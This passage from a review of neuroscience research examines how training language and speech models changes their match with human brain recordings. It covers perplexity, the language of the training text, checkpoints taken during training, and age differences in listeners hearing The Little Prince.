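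The kind of text seems to matter. *The Little Prince* is a story, and old books contain far more narrative and dialogue than an encyclopaedia. The table has only one score for each combination, so differences of a few thousandths could come from the random seed. But the gap between Wikipedia and every Gutenberg sample is larger and appears in both networks.

### Does better word prediction mean a higher brain score?

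Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. For N words it is

exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | context) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually occurs. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Lower is better.

Across their 43 models, Schrimpf and colleagues found that those better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Performance on a set of other language tasks, such as judging grammar or whether two sentences mean the same thing, did not correlate with brain scores. The correlation with next-word prediction was significant for the Pereira 2018 sentences and the short stories, but not for the electrode data. Models better at next-word prediction also tended to predict people's reading times better (r = 0.67). Schrimpf and colleagues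 concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

The *Little Prince* results do not fit this well. The one-layer GPT-2 predicted words better than the one-layer LSTM (perplexity 31 against 35) but had a lower brain score (0.080 against 0.096). Among the one-layer LSTMs trained on Gutenberg alone, perplexity improved with each larger sample while the brain score fell. BERT had both the lowest perplexity and the highest brain score of the four-layer models, but its perplexity is not comparable with the others' because it predicts each word from the words on both sides of it.

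The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.44 means that perplexity accounts for only about 19% of the variance in brain score across the 43 models, which ranged from simple word vectors to a network with 1.5 billion weights. Perplexity can separate high and low brain scores across that range and still fail to rank a few small networks that all predict words reasonably well. The models also differed in architecture, size and training text, any of which could improve both prediction and brain score. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that learning to predict words makes a network match the brain.

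Cheng and colleagues compared layers within the same network, using fMRI from three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories and electrode recordings from nine who had heard a 30-minute podcast. In all six text models, the last layer was best at predicting the next word, but the layer that best predicted brain responses was 40% to 70% of the way through the network. Even in a network trained only to predict the next word, the information that best matches the brain therefore differs at least partly from the information most useful for that prediction.

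### The language of the training text

If the kind of training text affects the match with brain responses, its language should affect it even more. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, using two networks with the same architecture and about 7 billion weights each. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is in English, and roughly 55% of Baichuan2's is in Chinese. They gave each network the transcripts of *The Little Prince* and used it to predict the brain responses of people who had listened to the story in their own language.

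| | English story and listeners | Chinese story and listeners |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.149 | 0.198 |

Each network did better in its main training language. This reversal cannot be explained by one network being better overall or one set of recordings being easier to predict. But the Chinese listeners always heard Chinese and the English listeners always heard English, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the listener's language from that of the story's language. LLaMA-2 may predict Chinese listeners' responses poorly just because it processes Chinese text poorly. The experiment also did not include untrained copies of the networks, so it is unclear how much of LLaMA-2's 0.117 comes from training.

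### Proteins, program code and children's stories

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether training on any large body of sequences helps a network predict brain responses. The paper used networks trained on proteins, which biologists write as sequences of letters. These networks are transformers that learn to fill in hidden items, as BERT does. Their predictions of fMRI responses from six people who read 243 of the Pereira 2018 sentences scored no higher than 0.03 after division by the noise ceiling, while the weakest text model scored 0.23.

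The study concludes that the match is specific to models trained on human language. It shows that training on arbitrary sequences is not enough, but the protein networks' vocabularies were also poorly suited to English. They consist mainly of letters for amino acids, so the networks can represent an English sentence only crudely, if at all. Untrained copies of GPT-2, which use an English tokeniser, have scored far above 0.03 on sentences from the same dataset. The protein networks' poor result may therefore be due as much to their vocabularies as to their training, and the study had no untrained baseline that could separate the two effects.

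A later experiment removed this handicap. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2, five on each of five collections, all with the same tokeniser. One collection was TinyStories, short children's stories in simple English. The other four were Python programs, C functions, and the same C functions translated into assembly language and into machine code, the numerical instructions a processor runs. Each trained copy processed about 500 million tokens. Three copies with random weights served as the baseline, and the score was the average over all 12 layers.

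| Dataset | Task | Random weights | Code | Stories | Gain from code | Gain from stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira 2018, 243 sentences | Reading | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 | +0.004 | +0.057 |
| Six-word sentences | Reading | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 | −0.007 | +0.051 |
| Eight-word sentences (electrodes) | Reading | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 | −0.005 | −0.004 |
| Short stories | Listening | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 | +0.009 | +0.014 |

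The "Code" column averages the four kinds of code, and the gains were calculated from unrounded scores. On the first two datasets, networks trained on stories scored much higher than networks trained on code (p < 0.001 after correction), which scored about the same as copies with random weights. A positive score for a network trained on code is therefore not evidence that it learned anything from code that is relevant to the brain's response to language.

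The baseline included only three networks with random weights, so the gains from training are less certain than the difference between training on stories and training on code. None of the gains remained significant after correction for 12 tests, although every network trained on stories scored higher than every random one on both datasets. Two more random networks would have taken almost no extra work and made this comparison stronger.

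In the listening data, by contrast, training on stories added 0.014 and training on code added 0.009, and the difference was not significant after correction. If these estimates are accurate, nearly two thirds of the gain did not require English, which resembles Millet and colleagues' finding that about 60% of wav2vec 2.0's gain did not require speech. But the 95% interval for the gain from code runs from −0.002 to 0.020, and the dataset, with only five listeners, is too small to show whether English text matters for predicting responses to heard speech.

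Parra also tested whether training on more abstract code would improve the match more. If general skill with structured sequences produced the match, Python should score highest, followed by C, assembly and machine code. This order did not appear in any layer on any dataset. The comparison is imperfect, because the networks were trained on the Python collection almost seven times over but on only about a third of the assembly collection.

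Knowing the words in the test sentences does not explain the advantage of stories. The Python collection contains 98% of the different words in the Pereira 2018 sentences, often as names or in strings, and the machine code contains 1%, yet networks trained on either one scored close to the random networks. Parra also replaced every content word in the children's stories with a made-up word, always the same one, and trained new networks on the result. These networks scored 0.115 on the 243 sentences, compared with 0.107 for networks trained on the original stories. Shuffling the words within each sentence did not clearly lower the score either.

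These results count against the idea that the gain reflects an understanding of sentences. A network whose training text never contained the word "sheep" cannot have learned what it means. It can still have learned how function words such as "the" and "of" behave, and how English sentences begin and end. On the Pereira 2018 sentences, the gain might also come from keeping better track of position and length. However, the gain from stories was nearly as large on the six-word sentences, which vary in neither, and this counts against position and length being the whole explanation. Parra did not run the made-up-word test on the six-word sentences.

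### Text and speech models on the same recordings

GPT-2's gain of 0.045 on *The Little Prince* should not be compared with the 0.010 that Millet and colleagues found for wav2vec 2.0. The GPT-2 figure is an average over the most responsive quarter of voxels, while the wav2vec 2.0 figure is an average over the whole cortex. The listeners were also mostly different people, and they heard different stories.

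A fair comparison of the gain from training in text and speech models needs both kinds of model, each with an untrained copy, on the same recordings. Two studies, one by Cheng and colleagues and one by Oota and colleagues, applied both kinds to the same listeners, but they compared trained networks. Cheng and colleagues also included a random baseline, which gives each word a random vector and passes it through a fixed random transformation. This baseline has neither the architecture of the text models nor any access to the sound, so subtracting its score would not give the training gain of either kind of model. Evanson and colleagues measured both gains on the same electrodes, using wav2vec 2.0 as the speech model and Llama 3.1 as the text model.

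Even then, the two gains have different baselines, because only the text model receives the transcript. If both networks reached the same brain score after training, the speech model could show the larger gain just because its untrained copy scored lower.

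## How the gain grows during training

Comparing a trained network with its untrained copy covers only the two ends of training. To follow what happens in between, researchers use checkpoints, copies of a network's weights saved at intervals during training, and fit a new encoding model to the activations from each one. If R(n) is the brain score after the network has processed n tokens, the gain so far is

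ΔR(n) = R(n) − R(0)

Plotting ΔR against n shows how much training the match with the brain requires. Plotting ΔR against the network's accuracy at predicting words shows whether the match keeps improving as the network gets better at its task. Networks change fastest early in training, so researchers usually space the checkpoints more closely then.

Another method is to train separate networks on corpora of different sizes, each until it stops improving on held-out text. A network with a small corpus goes through it many times, so the size of the corpus does not measure how much training the network has had. Most studies of either kind use text models and people who were reading.

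### Brain scores and word prediction

Caucheteux and King trained 36 transformers on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia, half to predict the next word and half to fill in hidden words. They tested about 100 checkpoints of each network, from its random starting weights to as many as 4.5 million weight updates, or roughly 35 passes through the text. At each checkpoint, they measured how often the network's first guess at a word was correct and used fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading Dutch sentences to compute every layer's brain score.

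| | fMRI | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Average brain score before training | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Correlation between brain score and accuracy, all layers | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| The same correlation, middle layers only | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Highest brain score of a next-word network | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| That network's accuracy | 32% | 43% |

The brain score rose with accuracy up to a point, but the most accurate networks, which predicted 46% of words correctly, had significantly lower brain scores than the best-matching ones. The highest fMRI score was 0.037 above the average for untrained networks, but this overstates the typical gain because it compares the best of many trained networks with an average.

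Accuracy, the number of updates and the brain score tend to rise together. To separate them, Caucheteux and King trained a random forest, a statistical model of many decision trees, to predict the brain score from each network's accuracy, amount of training, architecture, task and layer. They then shuffled one property at a time. Shuffling accuracy lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain scores the most, by 0.56 for fMRI and 0.51 for MEG, so accuracy was more informative than the amount of training. But the analysis did not include other abilities that improve along with word prediction, such as knowledge of grammar, any of which could raise the brain score.

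### How much text GPT-2 needs

Hosseini and colleagues used both methods with GPT-2 and the Pereira 2018 sentences, which participants read rather than heard. They trained four copies on different amounts of text from books and Wikipedia, ranging from 1 million to 1 billion words, and kept the checkpoint of each copy that best predicted held-out text. They then scored checkpoints of another copy, trained on a web corpus of 9 billion tokens. The table compares each network with a fully trained GPT-2.

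| Training text | Tokens processed | Brain score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 131 million | Significantly lower |
| 10 million words | 262 million | Significantly lower |
| 100 million words | 1.9 billion | No significant difference |
| 1 billion words | More than 40 billion | No significant difference |
| Web corpus, 0.1% of one pass | 10 million | Significantly lower |
| Web corpus, 1% of one pass | 105 million | Significantly lower |
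| Web corpus, 10% of one pass | 1.05 billion | No significant difference |
| Web corpus, one pass | 10.5 billion | No significant difference |

The two experiments agree well when training is measured by the number of tokens each network processed. The gain was incomplete after 262 million tokens or fewer and close to its maximum after about 1 billion. Switching the baseline between the two initialisations of GPT-2 changes the size of the gain, but not when the score levels off. The tests involved only a few readers, so they could have missed small differences between the later networks.

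Hosseini and colleagues stress the result for 100 million words because a child may hear 30 to 110 million words in the first ten years of life, though other estimates they cite go as low as 9 million. They conclude that GPT-2 can match the brain after a developmentally realistic amount of training. But the network trained on 100 million words went through its text about 14 times, assuming 1.3 tokens per word. The network that had processed 105 million tokens of the web corpus, without repeating any, scored significantly lower than the fully trained one. One hundred million words therefore seem to contain enough information to produce nearly the full gain, but GPT-2 needs many passes to extract it.

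The result is also less clear for other architectures. A BERT-like network trained on the same 100 million words still scored below its fully trained version.

As in the Dutch study, brain scores rose at first as word prediction improved, then levelled off. The *Little Prince* experiment with GPT-2, BERT and LSTMs found no consistent link between perplexity and brain score. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that this is because scores for long stories are too low to distinguish between networks. Another possibility is that the experiment compared only fully trained networks, which may all have reached the plateau.

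### Grammar and knowledge

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues asked which abilities develop at the same time as the brain score. They used eight language models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same text. They scored each model at 34 public checkpoints over about 300 billion tokens of training. The brain data came from five datasets, three from reading and two from listening, and they tested the regression on stories or topics it had not been fitted to.

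The brain score stayed near its untrained level until the models had trained on about 128 million tokens. It then rose steeply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and then levelled off or fell slightly. The curves looked much the same for all model sizes.

The researchers compared these curves with two kinds of test. Tests of formal competence measure knowledge of a language's rules. One of them, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Tests of functional competence measure what a model can do with language, such as answering school science questions or working out what is likely to happen next.

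Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving. Formal competence also explained significantly more of the variation in brain scores across checkpoints. This is good evidence that world knowledge and reasoning contribute little to the rise in brain scores. The evidence that grammar causes the rise is weaker, because anything a network learns in the first few billion tokens would follow a similar curve. The brain score also began to rise before the grammar scores did, though AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail tests may hide gradual progress in grammar.

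On the Pereira 2018 sentences, training raised the brain score in the language areas but hardly changed it in the primary visual cortex. This control makes a purely technical explanation less likely, because if training simply made activations easier to use in a regression, the score should have risen in both.

However, the averages are weak evidence about listening. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report scores on each dataset for SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. After 4 trillion tokens, its scores as a share of the noise ceiling were 1.05, 0.82 and 0.63 on the three reading datasets but only 0.13 and 0.05 on the two listening datasets. The reading scores therefore made up 93% of the sum used to calculate the average. A listening score of 0.05 corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.01.

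Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) provide better evidence from listeners in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*. To reduce noise, they averaged the fMRI responses of the English speakers who had heard *The Little Prince*. They then scored ten checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved after 1 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens of training. Their measure was how much better the model predicted the left hemisphere than the right, not the training gain.

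This left-sided advantage emerged abruptly at around 10 billion tokens. BLiMP scores rose around the same time, and the model's writing improved. After 1 billion tokens the model produced strings of common words in no grammatical order, and between 5 and 13 billion it began to write well-formed sentences. Its ability to recognise correctly nested brackets appeared well before the left-sided advantage. Its performance on arithmetic and on tests of knowledge and reasoning did not match the timing of the advantage either.

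The French and Chinese versions of the story provide a stronger test. OLMo-2 trained mostly on English, and its grammar developed later and more slowly in French and Chinese. The left-sided advantage also developed later and more slowly in French and Chinese listeners. The checkpoints were the same for all three languages, so the amount of training alone cannot explain the delay.

A growing difference between the hemispheres does not show when the brain score rises or levels off. The earliest checkpoint came after 1 billion tokens of training, by which point GPT-2 had made almost all of its gain in brain score for reading. The asymmetry may therefore reflect a later, more specific change than the initial rise.

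### Changes inside the network

A single score per checkpoint can hide opposite changes in different layers. In Hosseini and colleagues' web-trained GPT-2, the early layers came close to their best scores after about 100 million tokens and the late layers after about 1 billion. With further training, the early and middle layers became worse at predicting the brain, while the late layers improved until the end of the first full pass through the data. The overall score plateaus partly because these changes offset each other.

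The layer that best matches cortical responses can also change during training. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, divide processing into an early phase, which composes words into more abstract features, and a later phase. As training continues, the early phase takes up fewer layers. The same layer may therefore have a different function at different checkpoints, and its score may fall even if another layer still contains the same information.

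Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, examined how the activations in each layer change. They used 19 checkpoints of four Pythia models and the fMRI responses of five people to the six-word sentences. In any layer, each token of a sentence has a vector, and the vectors form a path from the first token to the last. If vₖ is the step from token k to the next, the curvature of the path is the average angle between successive steps:

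C = average of arccos[ (vₖ · vₖ₊₁) / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ]

A straight path has a curvature of zero. The researchers also measured entropy, which is low when the vectors in a sentence lie along only a few directions.

In the largest of the four models, which has 1 billion weights, the layers were fairly similar at first. After about 4,000 updates, or 8 billion tokens, they had clearly separated into two groups. Layers 4 to 15 had low curvature and low entropy, and the others had higher values. Layers 4 to 15 also predicted brain responses better than the other layers throughout training.

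The timing of this advantage differed between regions. In the temporal lobe, it was present by update 64 (about 130 million tokens) and remained stable. In the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG), it developed more gradually, and in one part of the IFG the high group did slightly better at first, though not significantly. Because these results concern the gap between two groups of layers, they do not show that the overall brain score rises earlier in the temporal lobe than in the frontal lobe. The temporal advantage appeared before the two groups had clearly separated, so the separation cannot have initially caused it.

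Curvature fell as the brain score rose, with a median correlation of −0.93 across regions in the largest model. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, so Liu and colleagues controlled for the amount of training and for lasting differences between layers. In the largest model, lower curvature still predicted a higher brain score in three of five regions and in the language areas as a whole. In each of the three smaller models, at most one of these six tests was significant. The evidence for a link between curvature and the brain score therefore comes mostly from the largest model.

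Cheng and colleagues studied a different property of text models, the intrinsic dimension of each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe its activations across many texts. In their six models, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension better predicted the fMRI responses of people listening to stories (a rank correlation of 0.88), and this relationship developed during training. When they included both intrinsic dimension and next-word prediction in one analysis of the fMRI data, next-word prediction no longer made a difference. They conclude that learning to predict words matters because it forces a network to build abstract features, and that other tasks might do so too.

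The layers that best match the brain are simpler by Liu and colleagues' measures and more complex by Cheng and colleagues'. Both findings can be true because Liu and colleagues' measures, curvature and entropy, describe the tokens within one sentence, while Cheng and colleagues' measure, intrinsic dimension, describes thousands of different passages. A layer can represent neighbouring words in similar ways and still distinguish between many different passages.

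### Why the gain levels off

Language models keep getting better at predicting words long after their brain scores stop rising, perhaps because their processing becomes less like that of humans. Caucheteux and King suggest that the networks specialise too much in word prediction, which is only part of what the brain does with language. Their data show the clearest decline in brain scores at high word-prediction accuracy.

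AlKhamissi and colleagues tested for drift using the time 180 people took to read each word of a set of stories. People tend to slow down at unexpected words, so a model that processes language as they do should predict those words less well. Up to about 2 billion tokens of training, models that matched reading times better also had higher brain scores. The relationship then disappeared, and in larger models it reversed. The researchers see this as a sign that models diverge from people once the models predict words better than people do.

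The lost correlation is weak evidence of drift, though, because a brain score that has stopped changing cannot correlate strongly with anything. Drift should also make brain scores fall, but most of the curves are closer to flat. SmolLM2's average score stayed between 0.47 and 0.54, with no clear trend, as training increased sixteenfold from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens.

Alternatively, the recordings may be too coarse to show later improvements. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that electrode recordings, which are finer than fMRI, might show gains for longer. The Dutch results fit this to some extent, since the MEG score peaked at a higher accuracy than the fMRI score. However, SmolLM2's score on the electrode data was 0.78 after 250 billion tokens and 0.82 after 4 trillion, with large fluctuations in between. This test is not decisive because untrained models already do well on that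 dataset.

The benchmark may also be exhausted, meaning that a model already predicts everything predictable in the data. This could apply to the Pereira 2018 sentences, on which SmolLM2 scored between 0.96 and 1.14 of the estimated ceiling. Scores above 1 mean that this ceiling is too low, so some room for improvement may remain. Exhaustion cannot explain the other datasets as easily. SmolLM2's scores on the two listening datasets also did not rise steadily, even though they never exceeded 0.26 of the ceiling. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks as a whole are not exhausted.

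AlKhamissi and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not require models to become less like the brain. Most of their analyses cover only the language areas, which may mainly represent the structure of language. After a few billion tokens, the models mostly gain knowledge and reasoning ability, which may depend on other brain networks. This explanation fits the early plateau and the continued growth of functional competence better than drift does. To test it, researchers would need recordings of people doing tasks that reliably engage those networks, with a separate response for each item. AlKhamissi and colleagues say no suitable public datasets exist yet.

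### Training and model size

Large models have usually processed more text than small ones, so a comparison of released models can confuse the effects of size and training. The Pythia models avoid this problem because they were all trained on the same amount of the same text. But larger models also have more units per layer, which gives the regression more inputs.

AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the 128 most language-selective units from every model. With the number of units held constant, larger models did not score higher, and the average score was lower at 6.9 billion weights than at 1 billion. By contrast, brain scores rose with model size in earlier studies cited by Cheng and colleagues.

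The ranking of the models hardly changed when 1,024 or 4,096 units were selected instead of 128. Selecting only 128 could put large models at a disadvantage if they spread the same information over more units. Extra size therefore seems to add little once the number of inputs is equal, whereas training raises the score in models of every size.

### The missing curve for speech models

No published study appears to have compared a speech model's checkpoints with the brain responses of people listening to speech. The closest is Pepino and colleagues' analysis, which compared checkpoints of the audio network EnCodecMAE with the fMRI responses to short natural sounds from their survey.

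They used representational similarity analysis, which does not involve an encoding model. For each pair of sounds, they calculated how much the network's activations and the brain responses differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. The network's similarity to the auditory cortex increased early in training and kept growing, faster in the last layers than in the first. Two separate groups of listeners showed very similar patterns.

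An early rise therefore occurs in at least one audio network as well as in text models. But the measure was not a brain score, and the task was to hear many kinds of brief sounds rather than to follow speech. Millet and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 networks on 600 hours of speech and measured the gain at the end of training. It is still unknown how many hours the gain takes to appear and whether it levels off as early as it does in text models.

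## Comparing the gain in children and adults

If networks learn some of the same things in training that people learn as they grow up, the training gain should be larger in adults than in young children. Only Evanson and colleagues appear to have tested this. They compared trained and untrained copies of wav2vec 2.0 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with electrode recordings from 46 French-speaking epilepsy patients who listened to *The Little Prince*.

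### The listeners and the networks

The patients stayed in hospital for five days on average. Each received a smartphone that played the audiobook in nine segments of about ten minutes, and they could listen whenever they liked. Participants heard an average of 6,146 of the book's 14,353 words. Anyone with at least five minutes of usable sound could be included.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups: ages 2 to 5, when children acquire the basics of language; 6 to 11, when they learn to read; and 12 or older. The oldest group therefore includes teenagers as well as adults.

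Llama 3.1's training text includes French, the listeners' language, but wav2vec 2.0 learned from English audiobooks. In Millet and colleagues' terms, wav2vec 2.0 was therefore a foreign-language network for everyone in the study.

### Encoding and decoding

For the encoding analysis, the researchers reduced the layers at 10% and 80% of each network's depth to 50 principal components each, then used these to predict the voltage at each electrode.

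Decoding reverses the regression and predicts the network's activations from the brain recording. For each word, the researchers took the recording from 2.5 seconds before the word began to 3.5 seconds after. At each moment in this window, a separate ridge regression predicted the 50 components from three successive samples at all of the participant's electrodes. Participants had an average of 161 electrodes, so each regression had about 480 inputs on average. The decoding score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual components on held-out words, averaged over the components and over the period from 1 second before word onset to 2 seconds after.

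Decoding can combine weak signals from many electrodes, whereas encoding tests each electrode separately. But a training gain is harder to interpret in decoding than in encoding, where the trained and untrained networks are both used to predict the same recording. Decoding uses the recording to predict each network's activations, and one network's activations may be easier to predict than the other's.

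Suppose, with invented numbers, that two networks contain the same information about words. In one, 25 of the 50 components carry it, each with a decoding score of 0.10. In the other, only 5 components carry it, with the same score each. If the rest score zero, the averages are 0.05 and 0.01, even though both networks might predict brain responses equally well. Averaging over components affects the size of a decoding gain more than its change with age, because every age group is compared with the same two networks.

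### An encoding gain at every age

Both networks matched brain activity better after training in all three age groups, including children aged 2 to 5. Their encoding scores rose most in the STG and STS.

The researchers also tested whether adding each trained network's deep layer to its shallow one improved the encoding score. Doing so raised the average score by 0.011 for wav2vec 2.0, but the change of −0.001 for Llama 3.1 was not significant. The extra inputs alone therefore probably do not explain wav2vec 2.0's improvement. Evanson and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1's shallow layer already represents words, while wav2vec 2.0 has to build word representations from sound.

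The timing of the decoding scores fits this explanation. The deep layer of wav2vec 2.0 could be decoded from the brain recordings for longer than its shallow layer, whereas both layers of Llama 3.1 could be decoded for a long time.

### A decoding gain that differs with age

The table gives the p-values for comparisons between age groups. The first three rows use phonetic and word features, and the others use the networks' activations.

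| Measure | 2–5 against 6–11 | 2–5 against 12+ | 6–11 against 12+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, phonetic and word features | 0.039 | 0.049 | Not given |
| Decoding, phonetic features | 0.128 | 0.387 | 0.643 |
| Decoding, word features | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.569 |
| Decoding, trained wav2vec 2.0 | 0.060 | 0.234 | 0.722 |
| Encoding, improvement from wav2vec 2.0's deep layer | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.700 |
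| Decoding, trained Llama 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.569 |
| Decoding, training gain for Llama 3.1 | 0.021 | 0.041 | Not given |

The last row is the main evidence that the training gain changes with age. The decoding gain for Llama 3.1 was larger in both older groups than in the youngest. Decoding of wav2vec 2.0 showed no clear age effect, although its deep layer added more to the encoding score in the older groups. That improvement is a difference between two layers of a trained network, so it is not a training gain.

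The evidence for an age effect is fairly weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only higher scores in the older group. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values for Llama 3.1's gain, to 0.04 and 0.08. The researchers describe corrections for testing many electrodes and moments in time, but not for making several age comparisons. Every significant result in the table also involves the same group of young children, so anything unusual about that group could produce all of them.

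The difference between the two networks is also uncertain. The age effect was significant for Llama 3.1 (p = 0.019) and not for wav2vec 2.0 (p = 0.060), but this does not establish that the two effects differ, especially when the p-values are so close. If they do differ, wav2vec 2.0's English training may be part of the reason. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) found that wav2vec 2.0 models trained on French represented English phonemes much less well than comparable models trained on English. A network trained on English probably has a similar disadvantage with French phonemes, and it has not been trained on French words.

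### Do the learned representations appear only in adults?

In their abstract, Evanson and colleagues write that the trained networks learned "representations that can only be identified in the adult human brain". This seems to contradict the encoding gain in children as young as 2.

Both results can be correct because the two analyses tested different things. The encoding analysis tested whether the gain was above zero within each age group, while the age comparison tested whether the decoding gain was larger in one group than in another. For example, an average gain of 0.004 in young children and 0.010 in older people (invented numbers) would be consistent with both results. Decoding may also pick out particular information that is harder to detect in young children, while the encoding gain reflects everything in the activations that helps to predict the recording.

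The results show that training Llama 3.1 improved decoding more in people aged 6 and over than in children aged 2 to 5. They do not show that only adults had a gain. A smaller gain in the youngest group does not mean that it had none, and children aged 6 to 11 also had a larger gain than that group.

It is also unclear what the older listeners' brains represent that the younger children's do not. Jean-Rémi King, one of the study's authors, says in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society press release *From Genetics to AI* (2026) that high-level features such as grammar continue to mature between ages 2 and 10. The study's word features were word frequency and part of speech, and part of speech is a narrow measure of grammar. King adds that the underlying mechanisms are still unknown.

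### Other explanations for the age difference

Weaker or noisier recordings from young children could produce a smaller gain even if their brains represented language in the same way. Phonetic and word features together predicted STG responses with a score of 0.053 in the youngest group, compared with 0.129 at ages 6 to 11 and 0.116 from age 12. If a lower noise ceiling caused this difference, it would reduce the scores of the trained and untrained models, and therefore the gain, by the same proportion. A gain of 0.010 in the middle group would become about 0.004 in the youngest.

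Decoding of phonetic features did not differ significantly between age groups. This counts against the explanation, because poor recordings should have lowered that decoding too, but the groups may have been too small to detect a difference. Comparing the ratio of untrained to trained scores between the groups would be a better check, because a lower noise ceiling would not change the ratio.

Young children may also have listened for less time or paid less attention. A regression fitted to five minutes of speech usually predicts less accurately than one fitted to 90 minutes. The paper gives the average listening time for all participants but not for each age group.

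Electrode positions also affect the comparison, because they differ from patient to patient. In a hypothetical example, the training gain is 0.020 in the STG and 0.005 in the other language areas at every age. If one group has half its electrodes in the STG and another has a quarter, with the rest in the other language areas, their average gains will be 0.0125 and 0.0088. The first group's average is 43% larger only because a greater share of its electrodes is in the STG.

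Electrode placement is a practical concern in recordings from children. In *Hierarchical speech encoding in the developing brain*, Kries, Ervin and colleagues (2026) recorded from about 13,000 electrodes in 101 patients aged 3 to 23. Electrode placement accounted for 12% of the variance in how well speech features predicted the recordings.

Poor coverage also makes it hard to show that a region does not respond. In Evanson and colleagues' data, the p-values for the occipital cortex were 0.250 in the youngest group and 0.125 in the middle one. These are the lowest p-values a one-sided Wilcoxon test can give with two and three people, respectively, so each result may come from only that many children. Similar caution applies to the failure to detect word information in some language areas in the youngest children.

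All participants had severe epilepsy, which can disrupt language development. Children who need electrodes at age 3 may also have a different form of the disease from people who first need them at 30. Kries and colleagues found no significant effect of years lived with epilepsy, but they note their study may have been too small to detect one.

Using a single random seed for each untrained network is a smaller problem for the age comparison, because an unrepresentative seed would probably affect all three groups. It could create an age difference only if the resulting network happened to match one group's recordings better than another's.

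Finally, the study compares different people at different ages, so it does not show how the gain changes as one child grows up. One participant had electrodes implanted twice, six months apart, but in different brain areas. The researchers counted the two sets of recordings as two participants.

### Other recordings from children

Other studies of children have not measured the training gain, but they can test whether the cortex's response to words develops later than its response to speech sounds. In a larger sample, Kries and colleagues found evidence that it does. Encoding became stronger with age for acoustic features and for word-related features, such as how unexpected a speech sound is given the words it could belong to. It did not become significantly stronger for phonetic features.

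An earlier study by the same group, *The developmental trajectory and neuroanatomical correlates of speech comprehension* (2025), found no significant age trend for any feature in 42 patients aged 5 to 20. But if most of the change happens before age 6, as Evanson and colleagues' results suggest, a sample that starts at 5 would miss it. Participants in both studies also heard only about three minutes of speech.

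*Understanding Speech and Language Development Using Intracranial Recordings* (Hamilton, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports that responses to speech sounds also develop late. In recordings from 50 patients aged 4 to 21 who were watching films, Heschl's gyrus responded strongly to acoustic information at all ages, but robust responses to phoneme categories did not appear until early adolescence. This conflicts with the finding that phonetic decoding is stable from age 2.

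Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Hamilton and colleagues measured fast activity, at 70 to 150 cycles a second, while Evanson and colleagues kept only fluctuations of up to 20 cycles a second. Phonetic information could also be detectable in young children long before it produces a strong response. It will remain uncertain whether phonetic representations are mature by age 2 until someone analyses both kinds of signal in the same children.

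Brain scans avoid the problem of epilepsy. Michalowski, writing for MIT's McGovern Institute, describes an fMRI study of hundreds of children and adolescents. By age four, the left side of the brain handled language, as in adults, but the language network became more responsive until around age 16. A stronger response would raise the brain scores of both trained and untrained networks, so the training gain could grow with age even if the brain represented nothing new.

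*Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a language-model comparison in healthy brains. The team scanned 23 Cantonese-speaking children aged 7 to 13 during a four-minute story and used a trained language model, Gemma 3 1B, to predict their brain responses. In the best-predicted quarter of voxels in each region, the prediction score averaged 0.174.

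That score does not show that the model's training mattered. The researchers fitted the regression to other children who had heard the same story, using 1,536 inputs for 324 moments. With so many inputs, a regression can learn the typical response at each moment of the story whatever the inputs represent, so an untrained network, which the researchers did not test, might have done nearly as well. They also chose the voxels by their scores on the test data, which inflates the average.

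Among the 16 children who took language tests, those with higher literacy scores had lower brain scores in one visual region, so the match did not simply improve with skill. Seven of the 16 had a learning disorder, and the researchers tested many regions, so this result needs replication.

### Is training like growing up?

Even a reliable age difference would not show that networks and children develop along the same path, because Evanson and colleagues compared only the two ends of training, random weights and final weights. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) incorrectly describes their study as an analysis of checkpoints in which the network moves from child-like to adult-like representations.

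Linnea Evanson's doctoral thesis, *Language acquisition in brains and deep learning algorithms* (2024), describes such an analysis, using 371 training steps of a speech model and an earlier sample of 32 patients. This analysis could supply the missing curve for speech models, but the thesis abstract does not give the result, and the 2025 paper does not include it.

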